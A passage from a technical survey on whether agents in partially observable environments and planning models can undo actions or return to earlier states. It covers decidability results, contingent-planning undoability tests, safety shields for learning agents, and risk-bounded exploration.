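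Lipton (2009), in *the unbounded power of randomness*, explains a method for checking whether a record contains as many a's as b's. The environment first compares the remainders when each count is divided by 1,000, and rejects the record if they differ. It then makes many passes through the record, tossing a coin for every letter on each pass. A letter wins a pass if all its coins land heads and not all of the other letter's do. The environment rejects the record if one letter reaches 100 wins before the other has any.

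If the counts are equal, each letter is equally likely to win, so a score of 100 to 0 has probability 1/2⁹⁹. If the counts differ but have the same remainder, they differ by at least 1,000. The rarer letter is then at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to win a pass, so a score of 100 to 0 is almost certain. A finite system can therefore compare numbers of any size, with a small chance of error.

If the program halts, the agent can write out a correct record as many times as the checks require, and it reaches the target with probability above 2/3. If the program never halts, every record of it halting contains an error, and the checks keep the agent's best probability of reaching the target below 1/3. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable. Fijalkow and colleagues trace the gap between the two probabilities to a 1989 result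 by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton. The construction can also make this gap wider.

The checks work only because the agent cannot see the coin tosses. If it could, it might falsify the record whenever the tosses meant that the checks would not detect it. If the tosses were visible, the best policy would also depend only on the visible state, and a standard method would find it in polynomial time.

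The problem becomes computable again if the return must happen within K steps, because there are then only finitely many plans to compare. Asadi and colleagues note that computing the best result is PSPACE-complete if K is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Discounting has a similar effect. If a return after N steps earns credit 0.9ᴺ, all returns after step 44 together contribute less than 0.01, so an algorithm that only needs to be accurate to within 0.01 can ignore them.

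It is also easier to decide whether an agent can avoid permanent damage than whether it can guarantee a return. *Revelations* proves that if an agent can make the probability of ever entering a forbidden state arbitrarily small, some policy makes it exactly 0. If no policy had zero risk, every policy would carry a risk of at least β^(2ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of states and β is the smallest positive transition probability. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, the lowest achievable risk can be approximated in every POMDP. An agent in the four-state problem can avoid getting lost by waiting forever, but then it never gets home.

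### Reliable actions in revealing POMDPs

In a revealing POMDP, where the agent sometimes learns its exact state, all three questions about known return are in EXPTIME. The proof by Asadi and colleagues relies on reliable actions. An action is reliable at a belief b if it preserves the agent's best probability V of achieving belief-reachability:

E[V(B₁)] = V(b),

where B₁ is the belief after the action. Every belief has at least one reliable action, because there are only finitely many actions and the best of them loses nothing.

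Restricting an agent to reliable actions can make it wait forever. Suppose the agent in the four-state problem recognises home but observes nothing else. Before it commits, its best probability of known return is 1. Waiting keeps this value at 1, so waiting is always reliable. Committing after n waits lowers the expected value to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so committing is never reliable.

Now suppose each state is announced with probability 0.1 when the agent enters it or remains in it. Once the agent learns that it is ready, committing becomes reliable and takes it home with certainty. Asadi and colleagues prove that, in any revealing POMDP, an agent that chooses at random among the reliable actions eventually becomes certain which state it is in, and that state is either a target or one from which no target is reachable. Reliable actions preserve the value on average, so this policy is optimal. An optimal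 policy therefore always exists in a revealing POMDP, and limit-sure return is the same as almost-sure return.

The proof also limits how far ahead an algorithm must look. With n states, m actions and a smallest positive probability δ for any combination of next state and signal, each block of n + 2 steps settles the outcome with probability at least δ²(δ/m)ⁿ. In the four-state problem with announcements, n = 4, m = 2 and δ = 0.05, so an algorithm that relies on this bound must look about 28 billion steps ahead to compute the best probability to within 0.01. An agent that waits for the announcement and then commits needs only 46 actions to get home with probability 0.99. The general algorithm keeps its running time exponential by rounding beliefs to a fine grid instead of examining every possible history.

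Asadi and colleagues' main results extend these time bounds to goals about infinite behaviour in revealing POMDPs. Their theorem about known return is a step towards those results, and their result for state return follows from that theorem through the test action described earlier. Both apply to return only if the agent knows its starting state. Otherwise we need the larger POMDP whose states pair a former state with a current one, and this POMDP is not revealing because the announcements do not identify the former state.

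### Support end components in posterior-deterministic POMDPs

In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, an agent that knows the current state will know every later state too. The problem is therefore trivial if the agent knows where it starts. If the start is uncertain, the theorem of Fijalkow and colleagues shows that an algorithm can approximate, to any accuracy, the best probability of returning to the former state. The theorem applies because the larger POMDP, whose states pair the former state with the current one, is still posterior-deterministic.

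The algorithm builds a tree of the beliefs that could follow from each action and observation. Some branches never end, because the agent can stay indefinitely within a set of supports. Fijalkow and colleagues call such a set a support end component if the agent, using only the actions specified for each support, can always stay in the set and get from any support in it to any other. The algorithm handles these components in two ways, depending on whether the agent can learn anything inside them.

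Suppose an agent has entered the room with the tiger, and the safe door is its only way back. Listening keeps the support at {left, right}, which forms a component where the observations have different probabilities in the two states. The agent can therefore become as confident as it likes by listening, so the algorithm replaces the belief with two branches, one for each position of the tiger. The agent can get back in both branches, so the supremum of its probability of getting back is 1. No policy attains this value, because no finite number of noisy observations rules out either door.

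*Revelations* describes a version of the tiger problem in which each listen has a 5% chance of producing a sound that proves where the tiger is. The agent can wait for this sound, which takes 20 listens on average, and then return with certainty.

If the observations inside a component never distinguish between the possible states, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs there. The algorithm lists these beliefs, along with every action that might lead out of the component, and chooses the best exit.

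Some endless branches lie outside any component. The alarm is an example, because a ring permanently changes the support, but silence may continue forever. On such branches, the algorithm removes states whose probability falls below ε/(2n), where ε is the permitted error and n is the number of states. With ε = 0.1 and four states, the cutoff is 0.0125. An agent that starts at 1/2 can therefore dismiss a fault after seven silences, when its probability is 1/129, or about 0.008. Together, the removals along a branch add at most ε/2 to the error.

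Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes in triply exponential time, a bound far too large to be a useful guarantee in practice. An approximation also can't settle limit-sure return, because it can't distinguish a best probability of exactly 1 from one slightly below it. For known return, we can record the current support in each state, as *Revelations* does for a related problem. This keeps the POMDP posterior-deterministic and turns known return into ordinary reachability, but it requires exponentially more states.

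### Exact belief return

None of these theorems directly covers a return to an uncertain belief. If we write a belief b as a row of probabilities, each action and the observation that follows multiply it by a matrix and rescale the result to sum to 1. A return to b is therefore possible exactly when some product of these matrices turns b into a positive multiple of itself.

Blondel and Canterini (2003) proved in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension* that no algorithm can decide, given two 47 × 47 matrices with nonnegative rational entries, whether all products formed by multiplying them in any order, with repetition, stay within some bound. This does not settle whether belief return is decidable, because it concerns the size of the products, not whether a product restores a given vector.

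We can settle the general case with the Post correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The input is a list of dominoes, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The question is whether we can lay some of them in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom spell the same word. We write the words with the digits 1 and 2 and read each as a base-3 fraction, so 12 becomes 0.12. Different words then give different numbers.

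Suppose a blind agent starts at p = 1/2 for a coin, and has these actions:

1. "Begin" removes the coin and secretly picks the top or bottom row with probability 1/2 each.
2. Each domino has its own action, which adds it to the left end of the row. A hidden switch moves at random so that its probability of being on equals the fraction spelled by the chosen row.
3. "Finish" puts the coin back. If the environment picked the top row, the coin shows heads when the switch is on. If it picked the bottom row, the coin shows heads when the switch is off.

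The switch can track these fractions without storing the whole word. If the switch is on with probability x, adding a word w of length k should change that probability to 0.w + x/3ᵏ. This happens if the switch turns on with probability 0.w when it is off and stays on with probability 0.w + 1/3ᵏ when it is on. Any action out of order, including finishing before adding a domino, permanently destroys the coin.

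If the top word gives the fraction t and the bottom word gives u, the probability of heads at the end is

½ · t + ½ · (1 − u) = ½ + (t − u)/2.

This equals 1/2 if and only if the two words are the same. The agent can therefore undo "begin", in the sense of belief return, if and only if the dominoes have a solution. Because the agent observes nothing, a fixed sequence of actions restores its belief either with certainty or not at all, so all three questions about return are undecidable. Nine hidden states are enough for the construction. But if the agent starts out certain of the hidden state, belief return is the same as known return, and the belief-support method can decide whether return is almost sure.

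The problem remains undecidable in general even if the agent only has to come within a fixed distance ε of the target belief. To come within ε of certainty about one state, a blind agent must raise that state's probability to at least 1 − ε/2. Madani and colleagues' result implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can do this.

Exact belief return is decidable for some narrower classes. A deterministic POMDP has only finitely many reachable beliefs, so an algorithm can search them all. In a posterior-deterministic POMDP, the earlier proof showed that a belief can return almost surely only if no observation along the way is informative and no states merge. Every belief on the way back therefore has the same probabilities as the original, possibly assigned to different states. With n states there are at most n! such beliefs, or about 3.6 million for ten states, and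 an algorithm can treat them as the visible states of an ordinary MDP.

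## Planning tests of whether an action can be undone from an unknown starting state

The algorithms described so far take a list of all hidden states as input. Automated planning uses more compact models, in which a state is a combination of facts, such as "the truck is at A" or "the package is in the truck". Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a billion states, too many to check one by one in practice. Planning researchers have therefore looked for ways to test whether an agent can undo an action from all of its possible starting states at once.

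In *On Reversing Actions*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) explained how undoing an action differs from ordinary planning. A planner normally has a known goal, but to undo an action it must return to the state before that action, and that state is "in general unknown".

An agent can sometimes undo an action without knowing the state. In an example from Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, a robot can reliably carry a block to a chosen place, but a block it throws may land anywhere. The robot can undo a throw by carrying the block back to its original place, wherever the block landed and however the other blocks are arranged. It only has to remember that place. If the carry action also had to specify the block's current location, a fixed reverse plan would work only if the block had landed at the location given in the plan. Eiter and colleagues call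 a plan with such a condition a conditional reverse plan.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, proposed computing a library of reverse plans in advance, so that an agent could look one up when something went wrong. For example, a shopping agent that discovers it has taken the wrong milk could put it back and resume its original plan. One reverse plan can undo several actions, since a single carry undoes any series of throws and carries of the same block. To build the library, they used conformant planning, which looks for a fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible state without any observations. They also suggested that agents could use reverse plans to find out which sequences they can undo and which are "committed choices".

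### Uniform and universal reversibility

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, brought the various definitions of reversibility into one framework. An action is universally reversible if an agent can undo it from every state in which it is possible. It is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions, called a reverse plan, undoes it from all the states under consideration. If a(s) is the state that action a produces from s, the two versions of universal reversibility differ only in their order:

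- Universal: for every state s, there is a sequence that leads from a(s) back to s.
- Universal and uniform: there is a sequence that, for every state s, leads from a(s) back to s.

We can read these as two extremes in what the agent knows about the earlier state. A uniform reverse plan works even if the agent knows only that the action was possible in that state. If the reverse plan may differ for each state, the agent has to know the state exactly to choose the right plan.

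Knowing that an action was possible can be enough to undo it. In the automata discussed earlier, every action was possible in every state, so an agent without observations could undo only permutations. Planning actions, however, have preconditions. For example, a truck can drive from A to B only if it is at A, so an agent that has just made this trip knows the truck started at A.

Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, studied actions that change only variables whose values the precondition fixes. They proved that such an action is universally and uniformly reversible if and only if it has a reverse plan that involves no other variables. Suppose the truck drives from A to B on a one-way road but can return through C. The reverse plan "drive to C, then to A" involves only the truck's position, so it works wherever the packages are.

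Now suppose a truck can enter a place only if no other truck is there. The same reverse plan then works only if C is free, which the precondition for driving from A to B does not guarantee. The action is no longer universally and uniformly reversible, although an agent that knows C is free can still undo it.

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), prove that a reverse plan cannot involve other facts. If the plan requires another fact to be true, it fails from a starting state where that fact is false. If the plan makes another fact true or false, two starting states that differ only in that fact lead to the same final state, so the plan restores at most one of them. The reverse plan merges the states here, whereas the original action merged them in the four-state ring.

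This result makes uniform reversibility much easier to test, because a planner can ignore every variable that the precondition does not mention. If the action cannot be undone in this simplified model, it is irreversible from every starting state, since ignoring variables can only make an action easier to undo. Chrpa and colleagues note that many actions in standard planning problems pass the test, including loading a truck, moving a block and turning part of a Rubik's cube. Morak and colleagues prove that testing a single instance is enough, so a result for one package and one truck holds for all packages and trucks.

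### A branching plan for all possible outcomes

Some agents fall between the two extremes because they can observe some facts and choose their actions accordingly. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) presents a test based on contingent plans, which can include observations and continue differently depending on what the agent sees.

The test divides the facts into three groups:

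| Facts | Value before the action | Value after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the precondition | Known | Known |
| Set by the action, but not required by the precondition ("overwritten") | Unknown | Known |
| Untouched by the action | Unknown | Same as before |

Daum and colleagues turn the search for a way back into a contingent planning problem:

1. The initial belief contains every state that the action could have produced.
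2. Each untouched fact has flags that record whether it was true or false before the action, and an "OK" flag that shows whether it has that value now. All the OK flags start switched on.
3. When the undo plan makes a fact true, its OK flag goes on if the fact was true before the action, and off if it was false. Making a fact false has the opposite effect.
4. The plan can observe any untouched fact and branch on the result.
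5. At the end of every branch, the precondition must hold again, every OK flag must be on, and every overwritten fact must have its earlier value.

In a concrete version of one of their examples, an agent switches off a heater that only two buttons can turn on again. Button 1 also turns on a light, and button 2 also turns it off. Switching off the heater doesn't affect the light, which may be on or off, so the initial belief contains both possibilities. Pressing button 1 keeps the OK flag on if the light was already on, but switches the flag off otherwise. No fixed sequence of button presses works in both cases, but a contingent plan does. The agent looks at the light, then presses button 1 if it is on and button 2 if it is off.

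Overwritten facts need different treatment, because observing them after the action reveals only their new values. Daum and colleagues create a separate planning problem for every combination of earlier values, so an action that overwrites k facts requires 2ᵏ problems. They expect k to be small in practice. They prove that all these problems have solutions if and only if an agent can undo the action after taking it in any state where it is applicable.

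In each of these problems, however, the planner already knows the earlier values it must restore. Suppose switching off the heater also turns off the light. If the light was on before, button 1 undoes the action, and if it was off, button 2 does. Both planning problems have solutions, so the action passes the test. But an agent that did not notice the light beforehand cannot tell which button to press, because the light is now off in either case.

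The test therefore shows that a way back physically exists from every state, but not that an agent with limited sensors can find it. The test uses beliefs as a compact way to check many states together, and its plans can observe every untouched fact without error, whatever sensors the real agent has.

The test could be adapted to check whether a particular agent can undo the action. The initial belief would contain only the states the agent considers possible, and the plan could use only observations from the agent's sensors. The earlier values of overwritten facts would be uncertain instead of fixed in advance, and each fact's OK flag would initially be on only if the action had left that fact's value unchanged. A solution would then be a plan that leaves the agent certain it has restored the earlier state, though it might not know which state that is. The heater that also turns off the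 light would fail this stricter test unless the agent already knew whether the light had been on.

### Switching a satellite's instrument back on

A harder case comes from Satellite, a standard planning problem about scheduling observations from space. To undo "switch off", the agent must switch the instrument on again, which deletes its calibration. The satellite must then turn to a calibration target, recalibrate, and turn back to its original direction. The turns it needs depend on that direction, so the plan has to observe the direction and branch.

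In 261 seconds, the planner found a plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 yes-or-no observations, which divide the plan into seven branches. The plan for undoing "switch on" has 26 ordinary actions and 6 observations, and took 265 seconds to find.

The planner could find these plans only after Daum and colleagues added the rule that the satellite always points somewhere. Without it, the initial belief includes an impossible state in which the satellite points nowhere and therefore cannot recalibrate. Planners can often derive such rules automatically, but if they miss one, the test may reject an action that an agent could undo from every state that can occur. If an action passes, an agent can undo it from all of these states, because the test covers them and possibly some impossible ones.

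If an agent can undo each individual action from every reachable state, it can always get back to its initial state by undoing its actions in reverse order. Conversely, an agent that can always get back to its initial state can undo any action by going there and repeating the actions that came before it. Daum and colleagues could therefore use tests of single actions to show that an agent can always return to its initial state. Before this, the only automatic method covered problems where each action can be undone in a single step.

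### Returning to a state that is at least as good

An agent sometimes cannot return to the exact original state and does not need to. In one simple planning problem, rewinding a film makes the fact "the film is rewound" true, and no action makes it false again. Rewinding also makes "the counter is at zero" false, but the agent can reset the counter. The agent can therefore restore every fact that was true in the original state, even though "the film is rewound" stays true.

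Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state afterwards in which every fact that was true before the action is true again, even if other facts have also become true. If goals and preconditions never require a fact to be false, such a state is at least as good as the original for every purpose in the model.

Rectifiability also doesn't require the agent to know which of the overwritten facts were true before. The agent can make them all true, so one planning problem is enough instead of 2ᵏ. After the heater switch has also turned off the light, pressing button 1 turns on both the heater and the light, which counts as a recovery whether or not the light was on originally.

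This is acceptable only if leaving the light on does no harm. If darkness matters, the model can include "the light is off" as a separate fact. The agent must then restore whichever of the two facts was true, so it again needs to know the earlier setting. Whether an agent can recover without this knowledge therefore depends partly on which facts the model's designer included.

The agent must still observe facts that the action doesn't change. For example, if a light was on, the agent must keep it on, and if it was off, some actions that need light may be unavailable. Neither case is harder in general, so a plan that works for one may not work for the other.

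### How many actions the planner could settle

Daum and colleagues tested rectifiability in 35 domains, or types of problem, from the International Planning Competitions of 1998 to 2014. They used four problems of different sizes from each domain. They used a simple check to set aside every action that a single further action could rectify, then sampled up to 50 of the remaining actions of each kind. This produced 48,800 contingent planning problems. The planner had ten minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each one.

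| Main result | Number of domains |
|---|---|
| A single further action could rectify every action | 9 |
| The planner found recovery plans that the simple check had missed | 4 |
| The planner proved that many actions were not rectifiable | 17 |
| The planner added little or nothing to the simple check | 4 |
| The planning problems were too large for the planner to read | 1 |

Most recovery plans took less than a second to find. In Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, the plan for undoing a flight is to refuel, fly back and refuel again. The exception was Satellite, where the planner settled the two difficult actions in only one of the four problems, so the plans described above come from the part of the domain that it could handle.

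The planner needed to search in only 1% of the cases where it proved that an action was not rectifiable, and those searches took 31 seconds on average. In 52% of the cases, a quick preliminary check showed that the goal was unreachable even if every untouched fact was true. In the other 47%, the planner's first estimate of the distance to the goal was infinite, which took an average of 6 seconds to establish.

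These negative results have the weakness mentioned earlier. In the GED domain, an agent can undo every action from every reachable state, but the planner classified many actions as not rectifiable because its initial belief still contained impossible states.

Checking every state separately would not have been realistic. On average, 174 untouched facts were relevant to undoing an action, and 174 yes-or-no facts have about 10⁵² combinations. The problems the planner settled averaged 93 such facts.

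Daum and colleagues also looked for plans that work from only some of the possible starting states. They let the planner use a "give up" action, which ends a branch successfully but at a high cost, and they averaged the cost over the two results of each observation. The lowest-cost plan therefore gives up only if no continuation could succeed from any of the remaining states.

This guarantee held only if the penalty for giving up was very high, which made the search infeasible. With a penalty of only 3, the planner found partial plans for five kinds of action. Four of these plans worked on one of two branches, and the fifth worked on three of four. The average gives both results of an observation equal weight, however likely each is, so these fractions are not probabilities of return. An agent with a belief could instead weight the results by their probabilities.

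### Undoing operations in the cloud

Cloud administrators need such tests because they manage virtual servers and disks through a fixed set of operations, some of which have lasting side effects. For example, many operations require stopping and restarting a server, which can overwrite settings that no available operation can restore.

In 2012 and 2013, Ingo Weber and colleagues described 35 operations from Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud as planning actions and built a tool to check whether an administrator could undo them. The tool limited the number of cases by assuming that all but a few relevant facts were false. It checked all the operations in 3 seconds, but it could miss cases where an operation could not be undone.

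The tool could also raise false alarms. A server must be stopped before it can be started, and a stopped server never has an internet address. The original model's precondition for starting a server did not mention the address, so the tool included the impossible case of a stopped server with an address and reported that an administrator could not always undo the start. Weber and colleagues corrected such errors by adding the missing preconditions by hand.

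Daum and colleagues ran their own test on both versions of the model. It classified all the operations correctly in about 15 seconds, even without the added preconditions, because it derived the necessary rules automatically. Under its classification, an administrator can undo every operation except the one that creates an autoscaling group, which adjusts the number of servers to match demand. That operation is rectifiable, so everything that was true before can be made true again, but something extra remains.

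The cloud problems were much smaller than most of the competition problems, with an average of about 10 relevant facts and a maximum of 22. As in the other experiments, the planner had complete information about the untouched facts. The results therefore show that the necessary operations exist, but an administrator must still know the earlier settings.

### Actions with uncertain outcomes

More recent research has mostly extended reversibility in other directions while assuming that the agent sees the current state. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) covers actions with several possible outcomes. Under its definitions, introduced earlier, the agent may get back (weak reversibility) or eventually will (strong reversibility).

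Their coin example shows that seeing the current state is not always enough to undo an action. An agent can undo a toss by tossing again until the coin shows its former face. If that face was heads, the agent must stop at heads and toss again at tails, and if it was tails, the agent must do the opposite. No policy based only on the current face can do both. A uniform policy in this setting therefore suits an agent that sees the current state but does not remember the earlier one.

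Weak reversibility can hide this problem. In another of their examples, an action called "vent" requires a closed window and opens both the window and the door, which may already have been open. The agent can then close only the window, or close the door and then the window. The first option restores the original state if the door was open before, and the second does if it was closed. A policy that allows both counts as a weak uniform way back because it might restore either state. But an agent that has forgotten whether the door was open can't use the policy to choose between them.

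Med, Morak and colleagues determined how hard these questions are in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (2025). Weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, with or without the requirement of a single policy, as is ordinary planning with deterministic outcomes. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete. These results are consistent with the polynomial-time methods for visible states described earlier, which take a complete list of states as input, whereas a planning model may describe exponentially many states with a short list of variables.

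The exact complexity of strong reversibility with a single policy is still open. The problem is EXPTIME-hard and belongs to NEXPTIME, so an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The difficulty is that policies for different starting states may interfere. If the routes back to two starting states pass through a shared state, a policy that depends only on the current state has no information about which route to continue. An agent that remembered its starting state could use a separate policy for each one.

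These algorithms would need further work to handle hidden states. Chrpa and colleagues note that contingent planning is EXPSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. The belief-support method described earlier takes time exponential in the number of states, and the number of states may itself be exponential in the number of variables.

### Restoring a list of tasks

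In hierarchical planning, an agent has a list of tasks and a set of methods for replacing large tasks with smaller ones. *Reversibility and Reachability in HTN Planning* (Med, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) considers lists that the agent must work through in a fixed order. Undoing a step can mean restoring the state of the world, the list of tasks, or both.

An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, as with state return and belief return. Choosing a method changes the agent's task list but not the world, so the state needs no undoing, but the agent may have no way to recover its earlier list. If the agent can only carry out tasks and cannot replace any, each step shortens its list, so it can never restore an earlier one.

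Such special cases are trivial to decide. If the agent can use both kinds of step, deciding whether it can restore the earlier list is EXPTIME-complete, whether or not it must also restore the state. However, this problem has no hidden state, since the agent can fully observe both the world and the list.

### The cost of going back

In November 2026, Canonaco and colleagues asked whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget. For weak reversibility, they count the successful route back that uses the least budget, starting from the action's least favourable outcome. For strong reversibility, they count the route that uses the most budget among those the policy might take. No finite budget is guaranteed to be enough for a policy that may have to repeat a failed step any number of times, as in the earlier shopping example.

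Researchers tested 1,871 actions from 20 benchmark domains with visible states and uncertain outcomes. For 900 actions, they found a single policy that may undo the action from every starting state. For 383 of the 900, a policy guarantees a return at a limited cost, never more than two steps if every step costs 1. For another 506, a policy guarantees an eventual return, but with no limit on the cost. All but two of these came from a single air-travel domain, so the proportion is weak evidence about planning problems in general.

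For 158 actions, the tests proved that at least one outcome is permanent from every starting state. They could not settle the remaining 813 actions, partly because they searched only for policies that involve the variables in the action's precondition.

A larger budget cannot help when an action merges starting states. Of the 1,871 actions, 693 can set a variable that their precondition does not mention. Two starting states that differ only in this variable can then lead to the same outcome, so no single policy based on the current state can guarantee a return to both. An agent might still undo such an action if it recorded the variable's value beforehand. If the variable is normally hidden, the agent has to observe it before acting.

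## Experiments with learning agents and safety filters

A planner can test an action before an agent takes it, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to take many actions before it knows what they do, and any of them may be irreversible. Researchers have tried to protect such agents by filtering out risky actions and by letting the agents ask for help. Depending on the method, the evidence for whether the agent can still go back is a belief support, a sequence of observations, or a label from a person.

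### Shields built from belief supports

A shield is a filter that checks each action a learning agent might take and blocks those that could lead to harm. The first shields assumed that the agent could see the state. Junges and colleagues built shields for POMDPs by computing a winning region, a set of belief supports from which the agent can almost surely reach its goal without entering a forbidden state. As in the belief-support method described earlier, the shield allows an action only if every support it might lead to is in the region.

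The agent can use any learning method to choose among the actions the shield allows. If it keeps trying all of them, it almost surely reaches the goal eventually. To build the shield, a designer needs to know which transitions are possible but doesn't need to know how probable they are.

Junges and colleagues tested the method in six small grid worlds:

| World | Task | What the agent cannot fully see | States | Possible supports | Share in the winning region |
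|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock | Which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 350,000 | Nearly all |
| Refuel | Cross the grid without running out of energy | Its position and battery level | 270 | 560 trillion | 0.02% |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches it | The other robot, beyond a short range | 4,232 | 110 million | About 90% |
| Avoid | Reach a corner without meeting patrols | Where the patrols are | 5,976 | 1.1 quadrillion | Nearly all |
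| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves | The other robot, beyond a short range | 4,705 | 64 billion | 0.0001% |
| Obstacle | Find the exit without entering a trap | Its own position | 37 | 1.1 billion | 4% |

Computing these regions took from 2 seconds for Obstacle to 167 seconds for Avoid. A standard model checker that analysed the whole process of supports solved only 3 of 12 test problems within limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

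In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues added these shields to agents that learn with neural networks. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each world and counted the episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule. The table gives averages over the six worlds for one standard learning method, REINFORCE.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
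|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are expected because the simulated worlds matched the shield's model. If the model left out a possible transition, the guarantee would no longer hold. The last row is more informative because it shows that agents can learn, though imperfectly, to behave safely from a shield that is later removed.

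Shields also helped agents learn by keeping them out of dead ends. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the door only from about 1% to 8%, and it barely improved the trained agent. Most supports in Evade are in the winning region, so the shield often blocks nothing. When it does block an action, the collision it prevents may have been very unlikely.

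Telling an agent its belief support is not enough to make it safe. One unshielded agent in Obstacle knew its support but not which of several squares it was in. It moved south twice because south had the highest estimated value, and hit a trap. In another test, an agent received its observation, its support and the list of allowed actions, but was free to ignore the list. It performed much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

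None of the six tasks requires the agent to return to where it started. An agent in Obstacle succeeds by reaching the exit, even if it can never go back. Refuel comes closest, because the shield makes the rover turn back and recharge before it might get too far from a charging station. In very short episodes, unshielded rovers sometimes did better by taking that risk.

With a home state as the goal, the same method would test for almost sure state return, or for known return if the agent could recognise home. It never tests for belief return, because a winning support stays winning when states are ruled out. In Evade, when the shield has blocked an agent's moves, the agent can scan the grid instead, which may narrow down the other robot's position and make more moves available.

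The number of supports limits how large a world a single shield can cover. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divided large worlds into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and built a shield for each part. Each part also included the squares just across the border, so its shield could check what happens when the agent leaves. Agents with these combined shields stayed safe in worlds about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses a different limitation by using models that specify probabilities only as ranges.

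### Accepting some risk of no return

A shield based on supports blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as firmly as one with an even chance. The 2012 requirement of Moldovan and Abbeel, introduced earlier for agents that are unsure of the map, is less strict. A policy π₁ for exploring until the recall is δ-safe if some single return policy π₂ satisfies

Σₘ b(m) · Pₘ(the agent gets home | π₁, then π₂) ≥ δ,

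where b(m) is the agent's probability that map m is correct.

Averaging the possible maps before calculating the agent's chance of getting home can give the wrong answer. Suppose a gate on the way home is permanently open or permanently locked, with probability 1/2 each. The agent's true chance of getting home through it is 1/2. If we averaged the two maps into one, each attempt to pass would succeed with probability 1/2, and an agent that kept trying would appear certain to get home.

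Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel instead computed a lower bound on the probability of return and required that bound to be at least δ. Every policy that meets this requirement is δ-safe, but the requirement sometimes rules out other δ-safe policies.

One experiment simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the exploration reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy.

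| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that averaged the maps first did just as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98.

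Because the rover sees its position, this experiment tests both state return and known return to a fixed home. It does not test belief return, since the trip is meant to teach the rover the map permanently. The requirement limits only the average risk across possible maps, so a policy that always gets home on 98% of them and never on the other 2% satisfies it at δ = 0.98. If the rover's beliefs about the terrain are wrong, its true chance of return may be much lower.

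More recent methods also limit risk, but they aim to avoid harm rather than to ensure that the agent can return. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an agent a risk budget q in each state. The agent may choose actions at random as long as the average upper bound on its probability of later disaster is at most q. The method requires the state to be visible to the agent.

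*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) covers hidden states but produces a complete policy instead of a filter. A planner suggests actions, and a learning algorithm turns them into a controller with finite memory. A model checker then computes the probability that the controller stays safe forever. If this probability is too low, the algorithm uses examples of failure from the model checker to improve the controller. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough controller exists, but checking a given one takes polynomial time.

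In one example, a robot sees only the colour of its square. It moves right three times, then goes up and down between two safe squares forever. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, so the robot reaches the safe pair as planned with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The safety test does not require these repeated visits, or a return to any other square.

### Judging reversibility from the order of observations

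Shields and safe exploration both need a model of the environment. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to estimate reversibility from experience alone. If an agent often sees an intact vase before a broken one but never the other way round, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

The estimator is a neural network that receives two observations from close together in the same episode, in shuffled order, and learns to predict which came first. The episode provides the true order, so training needs no human labels. For an action that leads from s to s′, the reversibility score is the network's estimated probability that s comes after s′ when both occur in an episode.

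If an agent keeps moving back and forth between s and s′, each comes first in about half the pairs, so the score is about 1/2. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, with a perfect estimator, the score is at least half the probability that the agent returns to s under its current policy. A very low score therefore means that the agent rarely returns.

A high score proves much less. Suppose every episode starts in s′. From there, the agent moves to s with probability 0.01 and otherwise falls into a pit. The action taken in s leads back to s′. Almost every episode that contains both states has the order s′, s, s′, so s comes after s′ in half of the pairs. The score is about 0.5, but the agent returns to s only 1% of the time after taking the action.

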